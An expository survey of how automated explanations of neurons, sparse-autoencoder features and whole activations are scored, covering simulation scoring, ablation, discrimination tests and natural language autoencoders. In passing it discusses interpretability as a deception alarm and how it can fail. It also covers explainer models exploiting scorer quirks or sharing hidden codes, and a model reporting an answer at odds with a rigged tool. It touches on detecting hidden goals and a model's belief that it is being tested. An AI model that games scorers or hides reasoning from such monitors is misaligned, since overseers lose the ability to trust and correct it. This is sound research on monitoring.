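# Predicting activations or distinguishing examples: how to judge an explanation of what happens inside a neural network

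## What is being explained, and how an explanation gets a score

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. Much of it relies on short written descriptions of the network's parts. To write one, a researcher, or more often now a language model, looks at the texts on which a part is active and summarizes them in a phrase such as "names of cities" or "verbs of returning". Large networks have millions of such parts, too many for people to check by hand, so researchers score the descriptions automatically. They disagree about whether the score should measure how well a description lets someone predict the part's activity or how well it lets someone distinguish texts that activate the part from texts that don't.

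### Neurons and features

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers, each of which computes new numbers from the old ones. An activation is any number, or list of numbers, that the network computes internally while it processes an input. A neuron is the smallest component with its own activation. It multiplies each number it receives by a weight learned in training, adds up the results, applies a simple function to the total (commonly one that replaces negative values with zero), and outputs a single number per token. Researchers say that a neuron "fires" on a word when this number is high there.

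Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to read a network neuron by neuron. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on the theory of deep learning, gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names, depending on context, a range that no short phrase covers.

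The best-known account of how such neurons arise is superposition, which Elhage and colleagues (2022) worked out on very small networks in *Toy Models of Superposition*. Suppose a layer has only two neurons, so its activations are points on a plane, but the network must represent three properties of the text. It can give each property its own direction in the plane, 120 degrees apart. Three such directions can't all line up with the two neurons' axes, so each neuron helps represent at least two properties. The directions interfere, but this does little harm if the properties seldom occur together. Whether large models work this way is less certain. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) still class superposition as a hypothesis in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field. Polysemantic neurons also appear in networks with spare capacity, according to *Feature Superposition in Neural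 Networks* (2026), and nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a trained model.

If the meaningful directions do not coincide with neurons, one can try to find the directions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network that does this. It takes the list of activations h at one point in the model, for one token, and computes a much longer list z in which nearly every entry is zero. From z it then rebuilds an approximation ĥ of the original. In the version that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained at OpenAI, the two steps are

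z = TopK(W₁(h − b)), ĥ = W₂z + b

where W₁, W₂ and b are numbers learned in training, and TopK keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero. Training makes the squared difference between h and ĥ as small as possible. Each column of W₂ is a direction, and ĥ is a sum of the few directions whose entries in z are not zero. Researchers call such a direction a feature, and its entry in z is the feature's activation on that token. (Barez and colleagues use "feature" more loosely, for any internal structure that corresponds to a concept people can understand.)

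An SAE can have millions of features, but most are rarely active, which strongly affects how one can score an explanation. Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million features on the activations of GPT-4. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) studied SAEs with fewer than 60 features active at once. They ran 10 million tokens of text through Google's Gemma 2 9B model, using SAEs with about 131,000 features per layer. On average, 30% of the features fired fewer than 200 times, and 15% never fired.

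*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) defines a unit as any part of the network whose activation is a single number that depends on the input, so neurons and features both count as units.

### Collecting, explaining, scoring

Automated methods for explaining units follow a three-step pattern set by *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023). The OpenAI team used GPT-4 to write and grade descriptions of neurons in the much smaller GPT-2.

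Researchers first run the network over a large body of text and record where each unit activates. They then give some of the activating excerpts to an explainer, a language model that writes the description. Paulo and colleagues show their explainer 40 excerpts of 32 tokens each, with the active tokens marked and their strengths listed. For one feature, the excerpts include "will return to", "circle back" and "forced to retreat", and the explainer's description amounts to words for directional movement or change, often a return or reversal. When the explainer sees only the strongest activations, its description tends to be specific but miss the weaker cases. Excerpts sampled from the full range of activation strengths lead to a description that covers more cases but is sometimes too vague to be useful.

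Finally, the scorer, a language model, receives the description and some new texts without their activations. It makes judgements about the texts that the researchers can compare with the recorded activations. Oikarinen and colleagues insist on separate data for explaining and scoring, because otherwise a description that merely listed the words in the explainer's excerpts would score very well.

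*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives a recent example of the whole procedure. It uses about 500,000 tokens of text for writing explanations and another 500,000 or so, from different articles, for scoring them. A Qwen model and a Mistral model each write descriptions and test the other's. For each feature, the test uses up to 50 activating examples and 50 inactive ones drawn at random, plus a harder batch of inactive examples on which a similar feature fires. The even split greatly overrepresents activating examples, which Paulo and colleagues put at less than 0.01% of the relevant contexts. It is practical because units fire so rarely that a purely random sample seldom gives a representative picture of their activity, as Atkinson and Feucht (2024) explain in *Automated Interpretability*.

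### The arithmetic of a score

The Pearson correlation, r, compares two lists of numbers, here the real activations a and the predicted activations p:

r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(pᵢ − p̄) / √[Σ(aᵢ − ā)² × Σ(pᵢ − p̄)²]

The bars denote averages. The result ranges from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relation. Suppose a unit's activations on four tokens are 0, 0, 4 and 8, and the scorer predicts 0, 2, 2 and 8. Both lists average 3. The numerator is 36 and the denominator is √(44 × 36), about 39.8, so r is 0.90. If every prediction were ten times larger, r would be the same, because it depends on the pattern of highs and lows and not on their absolute size.

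The other measures need only a verdict on each example, active or inactive. Count the true positives (TP, active examples that the scorer calls active), the false positives (FP, inactive examples it calls active), the false negatives (FN, active examples it misses) and the true negatives (TN). Then

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate the pair with an imaginary neuron that fires on pets and six images: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The explanation "animal" picks out all six. It catches the three real cases, for a recall of 1, but half of what it picks out is wrong, for a precision of 0.5. The explanation "dog" has a precision of 1 and, because it misses the cat, a recall of 0.67. Low precision is thus the mark of an explanation that is too broad, and low recall of one that is too narrow. (Some papers treat the explanation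 as the truth and the neuron as the guess, and the two names then change places.)

Plain accuracy, the share of correct verdicts, is misleading for units that rarely fire. If one text in a hundred activates a feature, a scorer that always answers "inactive" is right 99% of the time. Balanced accuracy averages the success rates on the active and the inactive examples:

balanced accuracy = ½ × [TP / (TP + FN) + TN / (TN + FP)]

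The lazy scorer now gets ½ × (0 + 1) = 0.5, no better than a coin toss.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, applies when the scorer gives each example a rating instead of a flat yes or no. The name refers to a graph, but there is an equivalent definition that is easier to use. Pair every active example with every inactive one:

AUROC = (pairs in which the active example has the higher rating + ½ × ties) / all pairs

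If two active examples have ratings of 0.9 and 0.4, and three inactive ones have 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, the active example has the higher rating in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. A value of 0.5 is again chance level.

Humans can take the same tests. *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), a study of SAE features in a medical search system, had five medical experts read descriptions of 30 features and rate, on a four-point scale, whether each feature would fire on a given passage. Fifteen passages were active and fifteen were not. Together, the experts missed three active passages and raised no false alarms, for a precision of 1, a recall of 0.8 and a balanced accuracy of 0.9. Their AUROC was 0.92, and their correlation with the activation labels was 0.81. The 30 features came from the 60 with the best automatic scores, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary features. The labels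 only marked passages as active or inactive, so the correlation doesn't show that the experts could predict how strongly a feature fires.

### Two standards and one feature

A July 2024 post by the research group EleutherAI discusses a feature that fires on the word "stop" when it follows "don't" or "won't". The example goes back to Bills and colleagues, who credit their co-author Leo Gao with discovering a "don't stop" neuron and with being the first to notice that explanations were too broad. A later paper by Gao and colleagues uses the phrases "don't stop" and "can't stop".

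Under the predictive standard, an explanation is good to the extent that a scorer can use it to predict activations. Under the discriminative standard, it is good to the extent that a scorer can use it to tell activating examples from non-activating ones. Suppose a feature fires on the first "stop" in "We won't stop at the next stop" but hardly at all on the second. To do well by the predictive standard, the scorer must assign a number to every token, high for the first "stop" and near zero for the second. If the feature fires more strongly after "don't" than after "won't", the numbers should reflect that too. By the discriminative standard, the scorer only has to separate texts like "please don't stop" from texts like "the bus stop was empty", regardless of how strongly the feature fires. The result depends heavily on which inactive texts the scorer is given. The explanation "the word *stop*"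 works perfectly if none of them contains the word, but badly if they all mention bus stops.

Bills and colleagues' simulation scoring follows the predictive standard, while Paulo and colleagues designed their detection and fuzzing tests for the discriminative one. The two approaches can rank the same explanations of the "stop" feature differently. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) interpret explanations strictly, so that a neuron must activate on all and only the texts that the explanation picks out. They also test what happens when they intervene on the neuron. This test belongs to a rival, interventionist standard, under which an explanation is judged by how well it predicts the effects of changing the unit.

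The choice matters to anyone who must act on an explanation without rereading the evidence behind it. Suppose an auditor uses a feature labeled "deception" as an alarm. If the feature fires only on lies in crime novels, the label is too broad, and the alarm may stay silent while a model misleads a user. The label is too narrow if the feature also fires on surprise parties and trade secrets, in which case the auditor will have to sort through false alarms. An auditor who wants the alarm to sound only above a certain level also needs to know how strongly the feature fires. A score that is insensitive to one of these faults won't reveal it, perhaps across millions of labels. When OpenAI announced the 2023 work, it warned that even high-scoring explanations could do very poorly on texts unlike those in the test, because the explanations only describe a correlation.

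### Explaining a single activation

The explanations discussed so far generalise about a unit across many inputs. Some newer methods instead explain one activation on one input. They describe what information the whole list of numbers at a single token holds. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, do this with a natural language autoencoder (NLA), a pair of models in which one turns an activation into text and the other rebuilds the activation from that text. They applied it to Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 at the end of the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The resulting text mentioned a rabbit, and the model went on to finish the couplet with that rhyme.

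Such a description is not based on a collection of activating excerpts, and there is no held-out set on which the same activation recurs, so the three-step procedure cannot be applied unchanged. The NLA is scored by how closely the rebuilt activation matches the original. The two kinds of explanation can overlap, though. *Activation Oracles* (2025), by Karvonen and colleagues, describes models that answer questions about whatever activations they receive, which can include SAE feature directions.

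Mistakes are also detected differently. A wrong description of a unit leads to wrong judgements on new texts. When a description of a single activation is wrong, it may make a false claim about the input, which a reader can catch by reading it, or about the model's reasoning, which is much harder to check. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports both problems and states that Anthropic has already used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before their release.

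## The case for predicting activations

A unit computes a function that turns each input into a number, its activation, so one way to explain the unit is to approximate that function in words people understand. Oikarinen and colleagues define the goal of an explanation this way. A natural test of such an approximation is how well it predicts activations. Bills and colleagues at OpenAI automated this test in May 2023 and called it simulation. In their 2025 survey, *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, Feldhus and Kopf still describe it as the most widespread automated way to evaluate descriptions.

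### Simulation scoring

*The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023) describes OpenAI's setup. OpenAI ran 60,000 random excerpts from GPT-2's training data, each 64 tokens long, through GPT-2 XL. For each neuron, it picked the five excerpts with the highest activation on a single token. The explainer received these as a list of tokens with the activation next to each one, and wrote a short description.

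The scorer then received the description and five to ten new excerpts, and had to predict the neuron's activation on every token, on a scale from 0 to 10. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) explains that the researchers averaged all eleven possible answers, weighted by the probability the scorer gave each, instead of using only its most likely answer. For example, if the scorer gave 8 a probability of 0.5, 6 a probability of 0.3 and 0 a probability of 0.2, the predicted activation was 5.8. The simulation score is the Pearson correlation between these predictions and the real activations.

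In the main version of the test, the neuron fires strongly on about half of the new excerpts, and the rest are random. The random excerpts penalize broad descriptions, which lead the scorer to expect activity where there is none. The strongly activating excerpts make up for how rarely a neuron fires and, according to Atkinson and Feucht, also show how well the method might work if researchers solved the problem of polysemantic neurons. Scores on random excerpts alone, which Bills and colleagues also reported, were much lower.

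Even so, the results were poor, with an average score of 0.15. The team generated explanations for all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, and just over 1,000 of them, about one in 300, scored at least 0.8. Scores were lower for later layers and for larger models. OpenAI added that most of the well-explained neurons were not very interesting.

The low scores were partly due to the explainer. GPT-4 wrote worse explanations than people did, and its scores improved when it generated possible counterexamples and revised its explanation based on the neuron's responses to them. Changing the prompt made less difference. Lee and colleagues tried five prompt formats with GPT-4 as the explainer, and the average score for random neurons was about 0.12 with each.

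Another experiment by Bills and colleagues suggests that many neurons have no good short description. They took a random direction in layer 10, a weighted combination of that layer's neurons, and had GPT-4 explain it and predict its activations. Then they adjusted the weights to increase the correlation between the real activations and the predictions, and repeated the process. The adjustment is a routine calculation because, with the predictions held fixed, the correlation is a smooth function of the weights. The resulting directions had an average score of 0.72, compared with 0.15 for the layer's neurons. This shows that explainable directions exist, but not that the network uses them, since the researchers selected them for being explainable.

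### Putting the predictions into the network

A high correlation doesn't show whether the remaining errors in the predictions matter to the network. To find out, Bills and colleagues replaced a neuron's real activations with the simulated ones and compared the network's outputs before and after. They called this ablation scoring:

ablation score = 1 − E[D(m(x, n = s(x)), m(x))] / E[D(m(x, n = μ), m(x))]

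Here m(x) stands for the network's next-token probabilities at each position in the text x, s(x) for the simulated activations of the neuron n, and μ for the neuron's mean activation. D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are and is 0 if they are identical. It is averaged over the positions in the text, and E is an average over texts. Suppose the average divergence from the network's original outputs is 0.020 when the researchers hold the neuron at its mean, and 0.005 when they use the simulated values. The score is 1 − 0.005/0.020 = 0.75. A perfect simulation scores 1, and one that does no better than the mean scores 0.

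The test involves an intervention, but the scorer still uses the explanation only to predict activations, not to predict how changing the neuron will affect the output.

Atkinson and Feucht call ablation scoring the paper's gold standard, but Bills and colleagues mostly used correlation. Ablation scoring took a lot of compute, since the network has to run again with the altered values, and they found that correlation was a reasonable proxy. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) later found a clear quadratic relationship between the two scores in an image classifier. Some such relationship is plausible, because if predictions have a correlation of r with the real activations and are rescaled as well as possible, their squared error is 1 − r² times the error of always guessing the mean. A correlation of 0.4 therefore removes only 16% of the error. Correlation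 may put explanations in roughly the right order, but it makes mediocre ones look better than they are. On random texts alone, most of the GPT-2 explanations had ablation scores close to 0.

### Why ask for numbers

The main attraction of the predictive standard is that vague descriptions score badly. Choi and colleagues at the research group Transluce give five candidate descriptions of one neuron in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The excerpts that activate the neuron most strongly include legal boilerplate in capital letters, Russian and Italian text, and software bug reports. A description that lists word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB" has a simulation score of 0.86. One about capital letters, especially A and B, has 0.28, and one about technical information or official documentation has 0.01. The last description is not exactly false, but it doesn't indicate which tokens activate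 the neuron. Ten excerpts of 64 tokens require 640 predictions, and any of them can be wrong.

People who read an explanation next to a neuron's top excerpts tend to judge it more favorably than simulation scoring does. Lee and colleagues had five members of their team rate GPT-4's explanations of neurons that had already scored above 0.35 in the OpenAI data. With the original prompt, the average rating was 4.4 out of 5, but the average simulation score for neurons from the same group was only 0.23. The simulation score was low partly because Lee and colleagues had to use a version of GPT-3.5 as the scorer, where OpenAI had used GPT-4. Still, an explanation can look nearly perfect to a careful reader and be of little help in predicting what the neuron does.

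The standard also takes account of how strongly a neuron fires. Oikarinen and Weng describe a neuron in the image classifier ResNet-50 that fires strongly on snow and skiing and more weakly on dog-like animals. If a test counts only the highest activations as "active", the explanation "snow and skiing" is adequate. With a lower cut-off, it is incomplete because it omits the animals. Correlation gives some weight to the animals and more to snow and skiing, without requiring a cut-off.

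That decision would often be arbitrary. The neurons in Llama have negative as well as positive activations, and Choi and colleagues write a separate description for each end of the range. One neuron, for example, has its highest values on phrases such as "east coast" and its lowest on places in the Pacific Northwest. Oikarinen and colleagues find it hard to choose one cut-off that works for all neurons, and think that turning activations into a yes or no throws away valuable information. The argument is weaker for SAE features, because most of them are exactly zero on nearly every token. Simulation scoring also loses some information about strength, because it rounds activations to a scale of eleven steps and uses a correlation, which ignores their absolute size.

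Oikarinen and colleagues also provide the best evidence that correlation is a sound measure. They took units whose correct concept they knew, along with labels showing which inputs contained that concept, and corrupted the labels in two ways. Randomly deleting half of the positive labels imitates an explanation that is too narrow, and adding an equal number of false ones imitates an explanation that is too broad. A good measure should give a lower score in both cases. Correlation did so for more than 99% of units in each test, while many popular measures failed at least one. Correlation was also the best measure at scoring correct explanations above incorrect ones.

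These results are for samples drawn evenly from the data. When Oikarinen and colleagues used the mixture of top and random inputs, correlation detected the extra labels for only 60% of units and fell from first place in the contest to near the bottom. When so many inputs in the sample activate the unit, few are left on which a broad explanation would predict wrongly. This seems to cause the bias toward recall that EleutherAI objects to in simulation scoring. The problem comes from the sample, not from predicting numbers. But testing an explanation of a neuron that seldom fires requires a large random sample, and having a language model predict the neuron's activation on every token takes a lot of compute.

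The scorer is another source of error. Feldhus and Kopf point out that a high score may reflect the scorer's skill at matching patterns more than the quality of the explanation, and shortcuts in the test data can also inflate scores. If the explainer and the scorer are the same model, as they were at OpenAI, they may also make the same errors or share a private code, so Oikarinen and Weng recommend using two different models. Bills and colleagues checked for private codes by asking people to compare explanations, and people preferred those with higher scores.

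### High activations and the rest

OpenAI warned that the explanations only describe a correlation, and conceded that they leave out a neuron's effects on the rest of the network. Its example is a neuron that fires on full stops. The neuron might be causing later layers to begin the next word with a capital letter, or it might be adding one to a count of sentences. "Fires on full stops" predicts the activations equally well in both cases, so it doesn't show which is right. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* suggests the concern was justified. It found high error rates and little or no causal effect even for the explanations to which GPT-4 assigned the highest confidence.

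Another limitation of the original test is that a high score mostly concerns a neuron's strongest activations. Oikarinen and Weng measured how much these activations contribute to what a neuron does. They set one neuron at a time in ResNet-50 to zero and recorded how the classifier's accuracy and loss (a measure of its error) changed on each image in a standard test collection. Then they ranked the images by how strongly the neuron fired on them and added up the changes, starting with the strongest.

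| Images with the highest activations | Share of the neuron's total effect |
|---|---|
| top 0.03% (15 images) | 0.26% |
| top 0.2% (100 images) | 1.5% |
| top 2% | 10% |
| top 10% | 31% |
| top 50% | 77% |

An image in the top 0.2% matters about seven times as much as an average one, but there are so few of these images that together they contribute very little. One widely used method of describing neurons looks only at the top 15 images, so it ignores more than 99% of the effect. These figures are for neurons in an image classifier, and may well be different for an SAE feature that is inactive on almost every input.

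This counts against the way Bills and colleagues sampled their excerpts, but it strengthens the case for prediction. If most of a neuron's effect comes from moderate activations, an explanation ought to predict those too. Oikarinen and Weng therefore describe each neuron as a weighted sum of up to ten concepts. One explanation begins "2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski + 1.97 × sled". To predict the neuron's activation on an image, a scorer estimates the probability that each concept is present, multiplies it by the concept's weight and adds up the results. This takes so little compute that they could score every explanation on 10,000 images, without singling out those with the highest activations.

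On ResNet-50, the average correlation was 0.38, twice that of the best earlier method. The ablation score, computed here with the classifier's loss instead of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, more than tripled from 0.02 to 0.07 but was still very far from 1.

A longer explanation has an advantage in such a test. However, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Top Activations*, found that the method still came first when they limited it to a single concept per neuron. Paid human raters also put it first overall. *Beyond Top Activations* suggests that this is likely because no other method in the comparison tried to explain the whole range of activations. Two newer systems built on large language models did no better than simpler ones. The paper attributes this partly to the newer systems' focus on the strongest activations, which made their explanations too specific.

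### Training explainers on the score

Because a simulation score is a single number that can be computed automatically, researchers can use it to train better explainers. Choi and colleagues did this to describe all 458,752 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They first had GPT-4o-mini write 50 descriptions for each of 2,000 neurons, ranked them by simulation score, and fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on the highest-scoring ones. The improved explainer then wrote 25 descriptions of every neuron, and the best went into a public database. A large general-purpose model would have been too slow to score them all, so they trained a small Llama model to predict activations directly from a description and a text. The whole job cost about $21,000, or 4.6 cents per neuron.

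Choi and colleagues compared the automatic descriptions with a human expert's on 100 random neurons. The automatic descriptions scored 0.61 on average and the expert's 0.55. The expert could see the scores while revising, but tried only about three descriptions per neuron, while the explainer tried 25. When a larger Llama model without special training did the scoring, both averages fell by more than a third, to 0.38 and 0.34. The difference between 0.61 and OpenAI's average of 0.15 doesn't show that descriptions became four times better, because the scorer and the subject model were different, and they tested on 20 top excerpts and only five random ones.

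They acknowledge that a scorer trained on such data can learn links between descriptions and activations that make no sense to people, and that an explainer trained on its scores may exploit those links. When they used the descriptions in a tool for inspecting and steering the model, they also found "bible" neurons that fired on texts with no biblical content. They concluded that such applications need descriptions that also predict where a neuron is not relevant, and a score that measures this.

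In later work from Transluce and MIT, the explainer no longer gets any excerpts. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) insert a feature's direction into a language model as if it were a word, and train the model to describe the feature. They define the right description as the one with the highest simulation score, but train on existing labels from Neuronpedia, an online catalogue of features. On SAE features that were not in its training data, the explainer's descriptions had an average simulation score of 0.45, slightly above the 0.43 of the catalogue's own labels. Copying the label of the most similar training feature scored only 0.34, so the explainer had learned more than how to match features to existing labels.

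Li and colleagues also tried the explainer on whole activations, which have no catalogued reference label to compare a description with. The simulation score still works for these. They treated the activation as a direction, measured how strongly other texts point the same way, and checked whether the description predicted this. The average score was about 0.50 for whole activations and 0.32 for differences between two activations. Natural language autoencoders are scored without other texts, by how accurately the activation is rebuilt. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) explains that this accuracy is also their training reward.

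## Rebuilding an activation from its description

In simulation scoring, a scorer predicts one number per token. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) has the harder task of recovering, from a few short paragraphs, the whole list of numbers that a model computes at a single token. In Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model that several later studies use, the list has 3,584 entries. No other method takes the predictive standard this far. Because researchers train NLAs directly on the score, the resulting texts show what the score rewards.

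### Two models and a loss

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues start from two copies of the model they want to explain. The first copy, the verbalizer, receives a fixed prompt to describe a vector, with the activation inserted in place of the numbers for a placeholder word. It then writes four or five short passages about the activation. The second copy, the reconstructor, keeps only the layers up to the one that the activation came from, usually about two thirds of the way through the model. It reads the passages, and a learned linear map turns its own activation at the last token into an estimate of the original.

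Call the original activation h, the text z and the guess AR(z). Training minimizes the loss

L = E‖h − AR(z)‖²

which is the squared distance between the original and the guess, averaged over many activations. Every activation is first scaled to length 1, so its original size plays no part in the score. The fraction of variance explained compares this loss with the error of always guessing the average activation h̄:

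FVE = 1 − L / E‖h − h̄‖²

If guessing the average gives an error of 0.50 and the reconstructions have an error of 0.15, the FVE is 0.70. For a single neuron, this would correspond to a correlation of about 0.84, the square root of 0.70. But the comparison favors the NLA because its reconstructor trains on the verbalizer's own texts, while OpenAI's scorer had no training on the explanations it read.

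The loss doesn't require the text to be readable or related to the activation's meaning. In some early runs, the text ended up garbled while the FVE rose. The first of two measures that prevent this is a warm start. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues cut off passages of text at random points and asked Claude Opus 4.5 which features of each passage a language model would use to predict what comes next. They trained the verbalizer to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the summaries. This training alone gives an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4. The summaries are Claude's guesses from reading the passage, not a record of what the model under study computed.

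The main phase is reinforcement learning. For the open models, the verbalizer writes several texts about each activation, the reconstructor rebuilds the activation from each text, and training makes the texts that led to the smallest errors more likely. At the same time, the reconstructor learns by ordinary regression to rebuild activations more accurately. The second measure is a penalty in this phase that lowers the verbalizer's reward when its next-word probabilities move away from those it gave after the warm start. Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that the warm start and this penalty, rather than the reconstruction objective, keep the text in fluent English.

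The FVE grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each equal gain takes more training than the last. The finished NLAs reach an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8. For Google's Gemma 3 27B, raising the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors.

### What improves with training

If a higher FVE meant better explanations, texts from later in training should be more informative. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this with five evaluations in which they knew what the activation ought to contain, such as a user's occupation when the context reveals it. Scores rose on all five for each of three Claude models, though some gains were small. On one classification task, the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 went from 83% to 86%. A language model with access to the original text would probably do well on every task, so the results are useful for comparing NLAs but don't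 show that an NLA reveals anything a reader of the text would miss. FVE is a poor guide when comparing different models. The Opus 4.6 NLA had the lowest FVE of the three and the best results on four of the five evaluations, though differences between the underlying models make this hard to interpret.

Reconstruction can also improve while other measures of an explanation get worse within a single training run. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained NLAs on Qwen3-8B for 500 rounds. Every evaluation improved sharply in the first 100. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but some of the other evaluations stayed flat or declined. One that declined tested whether the text named a plausible technique for a mathematics problem that the model was about to answer. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the text loses information that helps little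 in rebuilding the activation and gains information that helps more, even when an auditor would prefer the former.

To check for a hidden code, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the texts, shuffled their paragraphs or translated them into French before passing them to the reconstructor. The FVE fell only slightly, and the drop didn't grow during training. Condensing a text to two or three sentences lowered the FVE much more, as one would expect, because condensing removes information. The reconstructor therefore seems to rely mostly on the ordinary meaning of the words.

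Many of the claims in an NLA's texts are nevertheless false. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 split the texts from the Opus 4.6 NLA into separate claims about the input and check each one. Just under two thirds of the claims about the general theme were true, but only about a quarter of the claims about particular names or details were. For example, when the input was a passage on Korean historical records, the NLA correctly identified the subject but named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Claims that recurred at several neighboring tokens were more often true. The share of false claims stayed roughly flat throughout training while the FVE rose.

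Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also deleted claims one at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Removing true claims worsened it more than removing false ones, and removing false claims related to the passage worsened it more than removing unrelated ones. Both patterns were noisy, so the researchers consider the reconstructor a weak check on any individual claim.

The second pattern may explain why the false claims persist. The wrong chronicle still indicates Korean history, which a reconstructor can use. The loss penalizes a false claim only if the claim moves the reconstruction away from the target, and a nearly correct claim may move it closer.

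### Identifying an activation and saying what it does

The objection of Šekrst and Geld concerns claims about what the model is doing, not claims about the input. It has four steps:

1. A text passes the reconstruction test to the extent that the reconstructor can recover the activation from it.
2. For this, the text has to pick out which activation it is. It need not say what the activation does in the model's computation.
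3. An explanation is faithful only if the role it gives the activation is the role that the activation really plays.
4. A text can therefore pass the test while giving the activation a false role, and a high score doesn't establish that an explanation is faithful.

Their example is an explanation with two clauses. The first is that a state "fires on words like 'sorry' and 'unfortunately'", and the second is that it is "the model deciding to soften bad news". If the reconstructor needs only the first clause, deleting the second does not lower the score. Replacing the second with a false account, for example that the model is estimating the reader's social class, changes the score only as far as the new words shift the rebuilt activation. If that activation is still close enough to the target, the false account scores as well as the true one.

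The argument is valid, and its strength depends on the second step. The example illustrates this step but does not prove that real NLA texts behave this way. It assumes that the second clause contributes nothing, which Šekrst and Geld acknowledge is a limiting case. The example also reads more like the label of an SAE feature than like NLA text, because "fires on" generalizes over many inputs, whereas an NLA describes one token in one passage. Some words about the model's reasoning do matter to the reconstruction. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in one text, the rebuilt activation moved enough to be useful for steering the model.

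Šekrst and Geld reply that such an edit shows only that the word points to a different region of activation space. Whether the state plays the role that the word suggests is a separate question, which was answered by steering rather than by the reconstruction score. Similarly, the claim-deletion test removed only claims about the input text, so it provides no evidence about claims concerning the model's reasoning. The order of the results would also be expected if the reconstructor responded to closeness in meaning, since true claims are usually the closest.

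OpenAI acknowledged the same gap for its neuron that fires on full stops, so the objection applies to the predictive standard in general. It matters more for NLAs because their texts often describe plans and suspicions in fluent prose, which readers can easily mistake for the model's own report of its thinking.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues anticipated much of this. They write that nothing in the objective ties the text to the activation's meaning, and they advise people to read for themes, treat what they find as hypotheses and confirm it by other means. Their own cases follow this advice. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the NLA texts suggested that it had taken the user for a native Russian speaker long before it switched languages. The researchers then searched for and found faulty training examples that paired translated prompts with untranslated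 answers. In another case, the model reported its own answer of 491 to a sum, although a rigged tool had returned 492. The NLA texts suggested that it had worked out the answer in advance, and a separate method that traces the influence of SAE features supported this.

Šekrst and Geld accept these cases but think the advice is "sound exactly where it is least needed". Ordinary behavior can be checked in other ways, but a hidden goal, or a model's unspoken belief that it is being tested, leaves no independent record in a production model. Researchers have varied the conditions to see whether the NLA's signs of such a belief changed as expected. Šekrst and Geld think the results show that some state tracks the difference between tests and real use, but not that this state is a belief.

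The reply in effect grants the argument's conclusion, since nobody would need to confirm the claims if the FVE were enough to certify them. The remaining dispute is whether a check exists in the hard cases, and Šekrst and Geld concede more than they seem to by proposing one themselves. Their check is to edit the doubtful clause, rebuild the activation from both versions of the description, and mark the clause as unverified if the two activations are the same. If they differ, the next step is to add the difference to the model's activations and see whether its behavior changes as the clause implies. This requires no prior knowledge of the model's goals. It can't settle whether a state is a belief or a representation of the instructions, for example, but it can refute a claim about what the state causes. The objection therefore shows that the FVE can't certify the NLA's claims, but it does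 much less to undermine the NLA as a source of hypotheses.

### Prediction, or telling activations apart

Judged by its loss, reconstruction is pure prediction, because the loss compares the guess with a single target and involves no other candidates. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) describes the difference between predicting and distinguishing in terms of two games in which a speaker sees something and sends a message about it. The listener has to rebuild what the speaker saw in the generative game, and pick it out from several candidates in the discriminative game. Training a natural language autoencoder (NLA) is the generative game, but a person who reads the text to decide which of several accounts of the model is true is playing the discriminative game.

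The two games overlap, because a reconstruction can't beat the average activation unless the description distinguishes this activation from typical ones. How fine that distinction must be depends on how much of the variance comes from details, and the evidence suggests that little of it does. Bazzani and Mossing trained a reconstructor on only the last 12 tokens of the passage, with no description, and it reached an FVE of 0.64. They also gave an NLA the activations at 12 consecutive positions. It reached about 0.8, and its descriptions quoted 11 consecutive tokens of the passage on average. A description can therefore achieve much of a good score by copying the end of the input.

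*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) took 1,517 specific claims from the texts of a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, changed each to a false alternative, and measured whether the reconstruction got worse. Only about 2% of the changes made it noticeably worse, although the reconstructions as a whole scored 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The 2% is a lower bound, because in a control the method detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. Still, paraphrasing the texts did little harm to the reconstruction, while masking their content words ruined it, so the score seems to depend on the gist.

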